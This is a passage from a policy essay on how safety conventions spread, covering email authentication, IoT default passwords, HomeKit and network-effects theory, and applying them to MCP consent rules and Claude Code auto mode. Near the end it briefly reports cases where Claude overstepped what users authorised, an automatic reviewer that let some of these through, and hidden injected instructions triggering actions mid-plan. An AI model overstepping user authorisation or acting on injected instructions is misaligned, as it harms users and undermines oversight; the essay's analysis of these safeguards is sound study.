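DMARC, which dates from 2012, deals with both weaknesses. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the visible address, so passing for the criminal's own domain is no longer enough. The bank also publishes a policy that asks providers to refuse messages that fail ("reject"), put them somewhere like the spam folder ("quarantine"), or take no action ("none"). It can also request reports on failures, so it can start with "none", use the reports to find mistakes, and then tighten the policy.

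None of these measures hides a message from eavesdroppers. Engineers added STARTTLS in 2002 to do that, by letting one mail server request an encrypted connection with another. If the other server can't encrypt, or if anything goes wrong, the first one sends the message as plain text. This approach, called opportunistic encryption, stops someone who only listens to the traffic, but someone who can alter it can remove the request and read everything.

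### How slowly they spread

*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) measured all four repairs using records of Gmail's connections with other mail servers from January 2014 to April 2015 and a scan of the domains of the million most popular websites. Of those domains, 792,494 had working mail servers.

Gmail could authenticate 94% of the messages it received, using SPF, DKIM or both. But only 47% of the popular domains that received mail had published an SPF list, and 1.1% had a DMARC policy. The results differ so much because a few large providers send much of the world's mail. In May 2014, the share of Gmail's outgoing messages encrypted in transit rose from 47% to 71% in under three weeks, probably because Yahoo and Microsoft's Outlook had turned on encryption.

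Smaller operators often kept their software's default settings. Postfix and qmail, which ran on nearly 35% of the mail servers the researchers could identify, sent everything unencrypted unless an administrator changed a setting. The researchers also found 41,405 servers where something on the network was corrupting the request to encrypt. In Tunisia this affected 96% of the mail sent to Gmail. The cause may have been security equipment rather than an attack, since Cisco advertised devices that blocked encryption so that they could inspect messages.

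SPF has since become common, and *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5% of 12 million domains. DMARC took longer to spread. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280 million active domains. Länge and colleagues checked the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* analysed the top million in July 2026. The last column of the table gives the share of all domains whose owners use DMARC to ask providers to quarantine or reject forgeries.

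| Measurement | Domains | Any DMARC record | Quarantine or reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues, April 2015 | Top million, if they receive mail | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| APNIC, 2023 | 280 million active domains | 5.4% | About 2.4% |
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | About 26% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top million | About 46% | About 22% |

Among the top million domains, the number whose owners ask email providers to act on forgeries rose from 2,429 in 2015 to about 215,000 in 2026. Differences between the two lists of popular sites can't explain so large an increase. But 14 years after DMARC began, the owners of nearly four-fifths of these domains still don't ask for protection, or don't do so consistently. Some of these domains may never send email, but criminals can still forge their addresses.

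### Why domain owners held back

The domain's owner does the work, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Before Maria's bank can ask providers to reject messages that fail authentication, it has to find every system that sends mail for it, including outside newsletter and payroll services, and set each one up correctly. If it makes a mistake, its customers stop receiving its messages. Doing nothing mostly harms the people who believe the forgeries. A bank has a reputation to protect, but a small firm that nobody has impersonated may see no reason to start.

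Koga, an engineer at Internet Initiative Japan, gives three reasons why owners stay at "none": they have no problem now, they are afraid or unsure of what will happen, or they haven't sorted out which systems send their mail. A commenter on Berezin's article, who runs mail servers for family, gave the second reason. Large providers already put much of the family's mail in spam, and the commenter feared that a stricter policy would make things worse.

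The fear has some basis, because strict rules do lose legitimate mail. If Maria's old university address forwards to Gmail, the bank's message arrives from the university's machine, which isn't on the bank's SPF list. DKIM can survive forwarding, but mailing lists often change messages, which breaks the signature. Durumeric and colleagues report that Yahoo caused a flood of complaints and malfunctions when it adopted a "reject" policy for its own addresses in 2014.

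Receivers couldn't easily require authentication either. While many honest senders didn't authenticate, a provider that refused unauthenticated mail would have lost messages its customers wanted, and the customers would have blamed the provider.

The reports were supposed to help domain owners move to a stricter policy safely, but they seem to have made little difference. APNIC found that 70% of the domains that went from "none" to "reject" between 2022 and 2023 had not been asking for reports. About 29,000 records still contained placeholder addresses such as "me@example.com", which suggests that people had copied an example without filling in a real address.

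### The large receivers set conditions

Google moved first, in 2022, when it began to require some form of authentication on every message to a Gmail address. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%. In the same post, published in October 2023, Google announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo endorsed them. Acting together probably made the change safer for both companies, because a sender who failed the checks could not simply tell customers that Gmail was broken.

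Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that does so once counts as a bulk sender permanently. It must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, make the visible address match one of the authenticated domains, and encrypt the connection. It must also keep spam complaints low and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. Google introduced the penalties gradually and increased both temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025.

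Yahoo's *FAQs* likewise warn that mail may go to spam or be refused. Yahoo won't disclose how many messages make someone a bulk sender. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer accounts. Under its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, messages that don't comply go to the junk folder, and Microsoft may reject them if the sender doesn't fix the problem.

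All three companies made one large concession by accepting a DMARC policy of "none". A sender therefore has to prove that its own mail is genuine, but it doesn't have to ask receivers to block forgeries.

### What the rules achieved

Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%, according to Google figures reproduced in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The number of bulk senders following good security practice rose by 50%, according to the same figures. If the 65% fall came on top of the 75% fall after the 2022 rule, and Google measured both the same way, less than a tenth of the original unauthenticated mail was left.

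An outside count also shows a jump in DMARC records. Red Sift, a security company that sells DMARC services, tracked 72.85 million domains. Its *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* reports that 2.32 million of them added a record between February and mid-December 2024, more than twice the rate of a year earlier.

Most of these senders did what the rule required and no more. Berezin found that adoption jumped after the 2024 rules and enforcement then plateaued. In July 2026 only 46.9% of the domains with a DMARC record fully enforced a policy, and that share had fallen slightly over the previous month. The most common record, which 58,064 domains had published word for word, had a policy of "none" and no address for reports, so it didn't block forgeries or alert the owner to them. Länge and colleagues found more movement. The share of domains with the setting the researchers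 recommend (reject everything that fails, and collect reports) rose from 13.1% to 14.8% in eight months, but 89% of the domains in their sample didn't change category.

Less unauthenticated mail doesn't necessarily mean less fraud, because a criminal can register a domain that resembles a bank's and authenticate mail sent from it. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) examined mail to businesses in January 2020 and found that 10.4% of phishing messages passed DMARC, while fewer than half of legitimate messages did, so authentication was nearly useless for telling them apart. It should be a better signal now that more legitimate senders use it, but Lemos, a journalist, reported a year after the Google and Yahoo rules began that many of the same email threats were still reaching people.

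The rules have also kept some people from receiving legitimate mail. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the requirement that the addresses match. Microsoft's rule apparently blocked mail for at least one person who relied on forwarding. In a comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a customer describes buying event tickets with a personal address, used for more than 20 years, that forwards to an Outlook.com account. The message needed to unlock the tickets never arrived, and the customer blamed the new rule but offered no proof.

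### What remains of the 1982 design

Email shows that a protocol released without security can be partly secured later, though this took 42 years from Postel's specification and 21 years from SPF. The bulk rules don't apply to someone who sends a few hundred messages a day, and Google's don't cover the business accounts it hosts. A mail server can still give any sender address when it starts to send a message, but a large provider may now look up the domain's records before accepting the message.

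Encryption has changed in the same way. In 2015 Durumeric and colleagues wrote that providers couldn't reject unencrypted mail until nearly every server supported encryption. Google now rejects some unencrypted mail from bulk senders, so removing the request to encrypt can block a message instead of exposing it.

These repairs depended on a few companies that handle a lot of mail, just as encrypted browsing depended on browser makers. Mail handling has become more concentrated. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that received mail ran their own mail servers, and by July 2026 only 22.4% did. Google and Microsoft now receive the mail for 38.6% of such domains. Berezin warns that a filtering change at either company affects the whole system at once, and that the remaining small operators struggle to get their messages accepted. The bulk rules can't have caused most of this shift, which began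 years earlier, but they give the largest receivers more control over who can send email.

Email is good evidence that an early omission can last for decades (premise 2), and it gives some support for acting early on agent infrastructure. MCP's maintainers added a standard login method four months after release, while the protocol was still easy to change. But they left authorization optional, and many live servers still let anyone use their tools. If the makers of AI applications began to refuse such servers, much as Gmail refuses unauthenticated bulk mail, they would have to choose their requirement carefully. Google required a DMARC record, and many senders published one that does nothing. A rule that required only a login might lead to thousands of servers with the flawed logins that Zhou and colleagues found.

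## Connected devices and their default passwords

In 2016 nobody was in a position to reject insecure cameras the way Gmail could reject messages. Many manufacturers of internet-connected security cameras, home routers and video recorders gave every unit of a model the same factory password. Anyone who knew that password could log in to any unit they could reach online. Apple set a strict security standard for household devices, but most manufacturers declined to adopt it. Some governments later banned shared factory passwords.

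### Why manufacturers used one password

A shared password is the cheapest option for a factory, because every unit can carry identical software and every box can contain the same manual. With separate passwords, the factory has to generate one for each unit, load it and print it on a label. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) describes a rule requiring separate passwords as fairly easy to implement, with little maintenance afterwards. But manufacturers had almost no reason to take even a cheap extra step. Shoppers couldn't see the difference, and a camera that an attacker has taken over usually keeps working, so its owner may never notice. The harm falls on whoever the attacker uses it against. Rodríguez, Noroozian and colleagues (2021), in *Superspreaders*, call this lack of incentives the root cause, and argue that government guidelines don't address it.

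Many buyers couldn't have fixed the problem. Xiongmai, a Chinese company, supplied components for cameras and recorders with the password written into their built-in software. SC Magazine's *The times, they are a-changing* doubts that most owners knew the password existed, and says an ordinary person had no practical way to change it. According to Hackaday (2016), Xiongmai still blamed its users but agreed to recall up to 4.3 million older cameras. When the camera maker Dahua suggested that infected devices had probably been using the default password, Krebs on Security (2016) called the explanation "duplicitous".

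### The Mirai botnet

Mirai was a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely. It appeared on 1 August 2016 and grew by guessing devices' factory passwords. Its operators used it to flood websites and networks with so much traffic that real visitors couldn't get through.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the Mirai botnet's first seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses set aside for research to watch infected devices search for others to infect. Mirai's searches had a distinctive signature, which the researchers saw from 55.4 million addresses. That total greatly overstates the number of devices because home connections often change address, so they instead counted the devices searching at the start of each hour. To identify the devices, they matched them with records from regular internet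 scans, and could determine the type or manufacturer in just under a third of those records. They also set up decoy devices to collect copies of Mirai's software and obtained traffic records from companies that had defended the targets of its attacks.

Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then held between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November and fell to around 100,000 by the end of February 2017. In *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Bursztein, who co-wrote the paper, attributes the whole peak to factory passwords. The paper's timeline doesn't support this, because the last surge came after a new version began to exploit a software flaw in home routers. Passwords alone account for the earlier 200,000 to 300,000 infections, which were enough to cause serious disruption.

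On 21 September the botnet hit Krebs on Security, a journalist's site about computer crime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. Akamai then stopped protecting the site. A month later an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attackers were probably targeting gaming services. About 71% of the addresses in a sample from the Dyn attack matched Mirai, so other machines may have taken part. Lonestar Cell, a telephone company in Liberia, suffered 616 attacks. Bursztein reports that a man later confessed that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to take out its competitors. In November a faulty version of Mirai knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline while trying to infect them.

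Most people with infected devices were not the ones under attack. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infections in September, while about half the victims were in the United States. A camera owner in Bogotá had no more reason than the manufacturer to pay to protect an American website.

Antonakakis and colleagues contrast these devices with computers and phones, where a few security-conscious companies control the most sensitive software. Deutsche Telekom had similar control over its routers and could repair them quickly through automatic updates. Internet providers also had some power over other companies' devices. Infections on Telefónica's Colombian network fell by 98.5% in five months, which suggests the company intervened. But a provider can act only after someone has bought the device and plugged it in.

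Mirai was still infecting devices four years later. In the summer of 2020, Rodríguez and colleagues identified 31,950 infected devices in 68 countries, from 70 manufacturers. Only 43% of the manufacturers explained how to change a password, and 26% offered any advice on preventing attacks. Nine manufacturers accounted for almost half of the infections, so a government could have made a large difference by starting with those nine.

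### Apple's HomeKit

Apple introduced HomeKit in 2014 so that people could control lights, locks and thermostats from an iPhone. Apple could bar insecure products, but only from its own system. To join HomeKit, an accessory had to pass Apple's certification and contain a dedicated chip that proved to the iPhone that the accessory was approved.

By July 2015 only five approved products were on sale, according to MacRumors (2015). By January 2017 there were about 100, compared with more than 250 certified to work with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant (MacRumors, *Apple and Amazon Adopt Opposing Strategies as Smart Home War Heats Up*, 2017). The chip raised manufacturers' costs and ruled out upgrades to products they had already sold, and most decided not to use it, according to The Register's *Apple pulls massive HomeKit chip U-turn* (2017). The consultancy Wipro estimates that complications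 with the chip could add up to $10 to an accessory's retail price. Amazon let manufacturers connect their products through software alone. In June 2017 Apple announced that it would accept software authentication too.

HomeKit accessories faced other obstacles besides the chip. In 2015 MacRumors blamed the strong encryption that Apple required over low-power Bluetooth for making some accessories too slow to be useful. AppleInsider cites a source who reported delays of up to seven minutes on one device. It adds that Apple's own code had only recently become good enough for certification, and that Apple made manufacturers resubmit a product after every change. Fortune (2015) reported that Apple's delays in finishing the specification had held products back. The comparison with Alexa is unfair to HomeKit because Amazon's speakers were selling by the million, so manufacturers had good reason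 to support them whatever the certification involved.

Apple's security requirements very probably slowed adoption, but it is unclear how much the chip contributed. The best evidence about the chip is that Apple stopped requiring it, as part of a set of changes that AppleInsider says were meant to speed adoption. Apple kept its other checks, and manufacturers still needed certification before they could sell an accessory. The chief executive of Nanoleaf, which makes smart lights, said that Apple had found problems during certification that the company's own testing had missed.

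In December 2019 Apple, Amazon, Google and others announced a joint project called Connected Home over IP, and Apple highlighted its commitment to it at its 2020 developers' conference (ABI Research's *Apple's WWDC Return to Smart Home Reflects Industry Shifting to Automation*). The project later became Matter, a shared standard for household devices. Each Matter device carries a digital certificate, which the setup application checks to confirm where the device came from. Matter therefore kept Apple's requirement for proof of origin without requiring Apple's own chip, and Apple's main rivals adopted the same requirement, so a manufacturer within Matter can't avoid the check by choosing Amazon over Apple. But the certificate doesn't show how well a device is made, and a company selling cheap cameras with its own app can ignore Matter.

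### From voluntary codes to law

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for connected devices, which included the rule "no default passwords". *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021) quotes the report behind the code, which called for "moving the burden away from consumers". ETSI, a European standards body, published a specification with 13 similar practices in February 2019, and then a full standard, EN 303 645. The standard requires each device's password to be unique to that device or chosen by the user.

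Manufacturers were free to ignore both the code and the standard. A British government report, described in *Ask the Experts* (2020), argued against leaving the industry to regulate itself because companies lacked incentives to follow good practice. In 2019 the government began consulting on a law.

California passed a law in 2018 that requires manufacturers to give connected devices reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to over the internet can meet this requirement by having a password unique to each unit or by making the user set a new one before first use. Private citizens can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on state and local prosecutors.

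The British law came into force on 29 April 2024. It bans universal or easily guessable default passwords and requires manufacturers to publish how to report security problems and how long they will provide updates. Each manufacturer declares its own compliance, and InterTradeIreland notes that nobody else has to test the product. Retailers must check that the declaration exists, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can stop sales or order a recall, and fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

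The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as devices. Its reporting duties began on schedule on 11 September 2026 (Ireland's NCSC, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Manufacturers must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. They must file a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Companies previously disclosed such flaws mainly by choice, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

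| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on passwords | Who can act against a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 303 645 | Voluntary, but following it helps to show compliance with British law | Unique to each device, or chosen by the user | Nobody, unless a law or a buyer requires it |
| California's 2018 law | In force since January 2020 | Reasonable security, which a unique or newly set password can satisfy | State and local prosecutors |
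| British law | In force since April 2024 | No universal or easily guessable passwords | Retailers, if the declaration is missing, and the product safety office |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force. The product rules apply from 11 December 2027 | No specific rule, but default settings must be secure | National authorities |

### What is known about compliance

Since British manufacturers certify themselves, their declarations are weak evidence that they comply. *Am I Just Dumb?* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers bought six of Amazon's bestselling connected devices in the Netherlands and found no shared factory password on any of them. The only factory-set password they found on a device was a printer's, and it was unique to that printer.

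The researchers then gave 28 people standard government advice to change the default password and asked each to try it on three of the devices. In 33 of the 84 attempts, the participant found no password setting. In 50, they found the password for an online account, not for the device, and in all but one of those they believed they had followed the advice. On these devices, manufacturers seemed to have already fixed the problem that campaigns were asking people to fix.

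Default passwords may not have become less common because of the law. Van Harten and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 170 devices with available documentation, in which only 4.7% had a documented default password. No ban was yet in force, so some manufacturers had probably stopped using default passwords without one, perhaps because people now control many devices through an online account. Manuals may also omit default passwords. Bestselling products from established brands are a poor guide to the cheapest cameras, or to older devices, which the new laws don't cover.

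It is too early to judge compliance with the EU's reporting duties, but awareness of the Act looks poor. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), published by Greenbone, which sells security products, cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before.

Attackers have also moved on to other weaknesses. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes Kimwolf, a recent botnet that mainly targeted devices with a debugging service left open to the internet. After a takedown in March 2026, it split into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia's researchers report that the number of devices available for attacks each day rose from about 1 million to 8–9 million. A ban on shared passwords doesn't address open debugging services, but the EU's requirement for secure default settings might.

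### Strict rules without a gatekeeper

HomeKit counts against premise 4. Apple wrote stricter rules than its rivals, as premise 3 requires, and offered manufacturers that followed them access to iPhone customers. But manufacturers that Apple kept out of HomeKit could still reach many of the same homes through Amazon. The voluntary codes had even less force, because a manufacturer that ignored them lost nothing.

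Anthropic took the opposite approach with MCP by making consent a recommendation, and its rivals adopted the protocol within months. HomeKit is a weak defence of the softer wording, because a capitalised MUST for consent before deleting files or sending money would have burdened OpenAI much less than Apple's chip requirement burdened light bulb makers. The chip added a cost to every unit and forced manufacturers to redesign their products, while the maker of an AI application only has to write an approval prompt once, and ChatGPT already had one.

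The British law requires retailers to look for a declaration before they sell a device. Directories of MCP servers could make a similar check on servers, but users don't get the large companies' hosts through a directory. The Cyber Resilience Act covers apps and computer programs, so from December 2027 it could apply to AI applications sold in Europe that act as MCP hosts. If regulators decide that secure default settings include a confirmation prompt before a dangerous action, they will be able to act against a host without one, as MCP servers cannot.

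## When a first mover's safety conventions spread

In most of these histories, the safety rule existed for years before anyone made others follow it. The table compares these histories with Anthropic's scaling policy and the two main kinds of safety rule in MCP.

| Rule | Who wrote it | Present at the start? | Who could enforce it | Who paid | Were breaches visible? | What moved adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
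| Encrypted web traffic | Netscape | Soon after, as an option | Browser makers | Site owners | Yes, to the browser | Free certificates, hosting companies and pressure from browsers |
| Safer Windows defaults | Microsoft | No | Microsoft | Mostly Microsoft | After attacks | Worms and angry customers |
| Email authentication | Engineers, from 2003 | No | Receiving mail providers | Domain owners | Yes, to the receiver | Rules for bulk senders |
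| No shared factory passwords | Governments and ETSI | No | Retailers and regulators | Manufacturers | Rarely, to buyers | Laws, and perhaps the move to online accounts |
| HomeKit certification | Apple | Yes | Apple | Manufacturers | Yes, to Apple | Apple dropped the chip requirement |
| AI scaling policies | Anthropic | Before the most dangerous models | Each company, for itself | Each company | Only partly | Anthropic's example and a government deadline |
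| MCP logins and tokens | MCP's maintainers, with outside help | No | Servers, and hosts that refuse open servers | Server developers | Mostly | Hosting platforms, so far only in part |
| MCP consent to each action | Anthropic | Yes, as a recommendation | Only the host | Host makers and users | Not to servers | Rivals wrote or kept their own prompts |

Writing a safety convention early made little difference by itself. Most web traffic remained unencrypted for two decades after HTTPS appeared, and adoption of DMARC jumped once Gmail and Yahoo required it from bulk senders.

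### Why early choices last

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models a buyer who will pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer apart from its network, and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have *y* users. These expectations can be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect one company to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. If every company's product works with the others, *y* is the whole market for all of them, so no company has the advantage of a bigger network.

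In this model, companies with small networks tend to favour compatibility and companies with large ones tend to oppose it. That gives Anthropic, whose chatbot had far fewer users than ChatGPT in 2024, an ordinary commercial reason to give a connector away. OpenAI's quick adoption fits the model less well, perhaps because the network that mattered was the growing stock of MCP servers, which OpenAI could connect to with little effort.

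Network effects can also make the worse of two technologies win. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, explains a 1989 model by the economist W. Brian Arthur in which newcomers arrive one at a time, and what each gains depends on how many people have already adopted the same technology:

| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
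| Gain from technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, which offers a gain of 10, over B, which offers 4. Everyone after that does the same, because A keeps improving while B still has no users. The person who arrives after 90 others gains 19, but would have gained 31 if those 90 had all chosen B. Suppose A is a protocol that developers can learn in half an hour, and B is one with strict safety rules that help only when attackers take an interest. Developers choosing one by one would end up with A.

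The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can look ahead, and that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that foresight is often poor when a technology is new. This fits Farrell and Saloner's (1985) finding in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that companies with incomplete information can get stuck with an inferior standard, while companies with the same preferences and complete information don't.

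This exchange contains the best theoretical case for a safety-focused lab, which might recognise B's advantages before others do and pay to promote it early. A lab that gives its protocol away can't recover that money by raising the price later, so it would have to value the safety for its own sake or earn its money elsewhere. Anthropic could claim to do both, but the protocol it released was closer to A.

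*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the standard typewriter keyboard to explain what makes an early choice hard to reverse. Typists' skills had to match their machines, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful, and retraining was expensive. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on the layout. How much harm this did is less certain. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most.

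David's three conditions apply much more to MCP's message format than to its consent rules. Thousands of servers and hosts have to agree on the format, so it is hard to change. A host's maker can change its approval prompts in a single update without breaking compatibility with any server. Premise 2 is therefore strong for message formats and login procedures, but weak for rules about whether an agent asks before it acts.

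### Why security comes late

Network effects also reward companies that release a product before it is secure. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. When being early matters so much, it is rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A platform also needs outside developers, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson's description of Windows also fits the first version of MCP.

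Anderson's other main point is that security suffers when the party able to protect a system isn't the one harmed if it fails. When a bank and a customer disagreed about a cash machine transaction, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. With agents, the company that makes the host decides whether it asks the user before acting, but the user is the one who loses files if the action does damage.

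In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a study for the Internet Architecture Board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) compare eight cases and reach a similar conclusion about timing. The protocols that succeeded met a real need and were useful to early adopters before everyone else joined. Security made little difference at first, since attackers often ignore a protocol until it is popular. Flaws matter more after that, but a protocol can survive them if engineers can extend it. Some early online games couldn't be repaired this way, and cheating eventually ruined them.

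MCP's rapid adoption is therefore no evidence that its rules are safe. The study also weakens the case for hurrying, because a protocol can start without full protection as long as its design allows protection to be added later. MCP's design allows this, as its four revisions in sixteen months show. But adding protection later can take decades, as it did for email.

### What it takes for a safety rule to spread

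In the clearest successes, someone other than the party bound by the rule could detect a breach and refuse to deal with the offender. Chrome can detect an unencrypted page, and Gmail can detect an unauthenticated message. A dozen developers have published policies with elements similar to Anthropic's scaling policy, even though nobody was in a position to refuse to deal with them. However, they copied a kind of document, and it is much harder to check whether a company follows its policy than whether the policy exists.

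HomeKit is a more serious exception, because Apple could turn accessories away but their makers could go to Amazon instead. A refusal works only if it denies the offender something they can't easily get elsewhere. Few site owners can do without Chrome's users, or newsletter publishers without Gmail's. If no single company is that important, several can act together, as Google and Yahoo did, or a law can bind every shop.

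SSH, a program for logging in securely to distant computers, spread without a gatekeeper requiring it. Thaler and Aboba say this was partly because the people who had to install it were the ones who benefited. Gatekeepers matter when one group does the work and another benefits. With email, Gmail's threat to reject unauthenticated mail gave senders their own reason to authenticate it. The work also has to be easy, as it became for many sites once Let's Encrypt automated certificates.

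Finally, somebody has to be able to change the rule after people have adopted the product. Microsoft could switch on a firewall in computers that people already owned, but many camera owners had no practical way to change a factory password. WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, became very widely used even though it was badly designed and engineers couldn't extend it. But they could extend the Wi-Fi standard around it, which let them develop replacements.

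### Strict rules and loose rules

A strict rule limits a standard's influence by slowing its adoption, as happened with HomeKit. If the rule is loose, it can spread without its safety content, which was the problem with MCP's consent rules.

SSH suggests a middle way. When a user first connects to a machine, SSH lets them accept its identity without proof. Experts criticised this "leap of faith", and the first version was open to attackers who placed themselves between the two machines. But SSH was much easier to install than the stricter alternatives, which needed a central key server or keys arranged in advance. Its designers relaxed the identity check but kept encryption in the connection itself, so nobody could use SSH without it. By contrast, a company can use all of MCP's tools without the consent prompts.

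The other way is to start with a looser rule and tighten it later, as Google did with unencrypted sites and bulk email. This requires someone who still has leverage when the rule is tightened, and the foundation that oversees MCP can't disconnect a host that ignores a new rule.

For logins, MCP meets most of the conditions. A host can detect that a remote server has no login, and server developers would find it hard to do without ChatGPT or Claude. Platforms such as Smithery make compliance easy, and MCP's maintainers can revise the rules. MCP does not meet the condition that hosts refuse noncompliant servers, because OpenAI lets users connect servers without authentication.

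The maintainers can revise the text on consent, but servers can't detect when a host violates it, and a host that does so loses no connections. Host makers have some incentive to get consent anyway, because a bad tool call harms their own customers. That may be why ChatGPT asked for confirmation before MCP existed. But the incentive is weak while customers can't tell which agents are safe, and a race to the top needs safer products to win customers. Anderson compares security products to used cars, where sellers know which ones are bad and buyers don't, so bad products tend to drive out good ones.

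### Who could enforce consent now

The makers of large hosts can act fastest because each controls its own defaults. They can't control how other hosts prompt users, but they can set conditions for servers. Anthropic and OpenAI could list only servers that request confirmation before deleting data or sending money, and that stop if the host can't show the request to the user. Yao and colleagues estimated that 90% of irreversible tools had no confirmation step, so this condition would change a lot of software. A carelessly built host could still answer the request on the user's behalf.

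Business customers have more direct control, because their administrators can fix the permission setting for everyone who uses Claude Code in the company, or disable automatic approval. They don't necessarily choose the stricter option. Garner Health, for example, made automatic approval the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

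Regulators could set rules for every host sold in their market, perhaps under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Anthropic was wary of such rules in its submission to NIST. It wrote that controls in individual products are harder to standardise from outside than tests of models, and that NIST should have "a clear theory" of what product standards would add. The history of consent in MCP shows what they would add, because a regulator can check whether a host asks users for consent, which no server can do.

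### Approval prompts as the wrong norm

People need to know whether a consent rule works before they enforce it. Much of the best evidence against asking about every action comes from Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

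Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

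The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than people whose own work was at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the decline over a session is what you'd expect from consent fatigue, and it's hard to explain by low stakes alone.

One of Anthropic's alternatives to constant prompts is Plan Mode, in which Claude studies the task without changing anything, then presents a plan that the user can edit and approve. A user might see "check Thursday, create the event, invite Maria" and approve all three steps at once. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests they read plans more closely, although many may just want a different approach. A plan can't list an action that an attacker's hidden instruction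 triggers halfway through. Anthropic also told NIST that plan review works only if plans are short enough to read.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do by restricting which files and networks it can reach, without asking anyone for permission. Anthropic describes it as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new ability needs its own configuration. An agent that has to send Maria an invitation also needs a way to reach outside the sandbox.

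Auto mode goes further and replaces most requests for permission. Claude Code used to ask by default before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. In auto mode, safe actions go ahead, and the reviewer blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another approach or asks the user. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow on those plans.

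The automatic reviewer makes mistakes about consent too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An instruction to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

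Seventeen days before the August change, MCP's maintainers published a revision that still recommended that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Anthropic, which wrote this norm, moved away from it in less than two years. That quick change is the strongest defence of the original SHOULD. If Anthropic had written in 2024 that hosts MUST ask a person before every call, and rivals had complied, the industry might now be stuck with a safeguard that caught about one in seven dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

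It also makes premise 2, which relies on early patterns lasting, harder to reconcile with Anthropic's warning to NIST against fixing design patterns too soon. Anthropic gave the example of systems with several agents, where companies are still trying very different designs. A specification is easier to revise than a law, as a defender could point out. But being first matters less if the industry can easily revise its conventions, and if it can't, a first mover's mistakes will last too.

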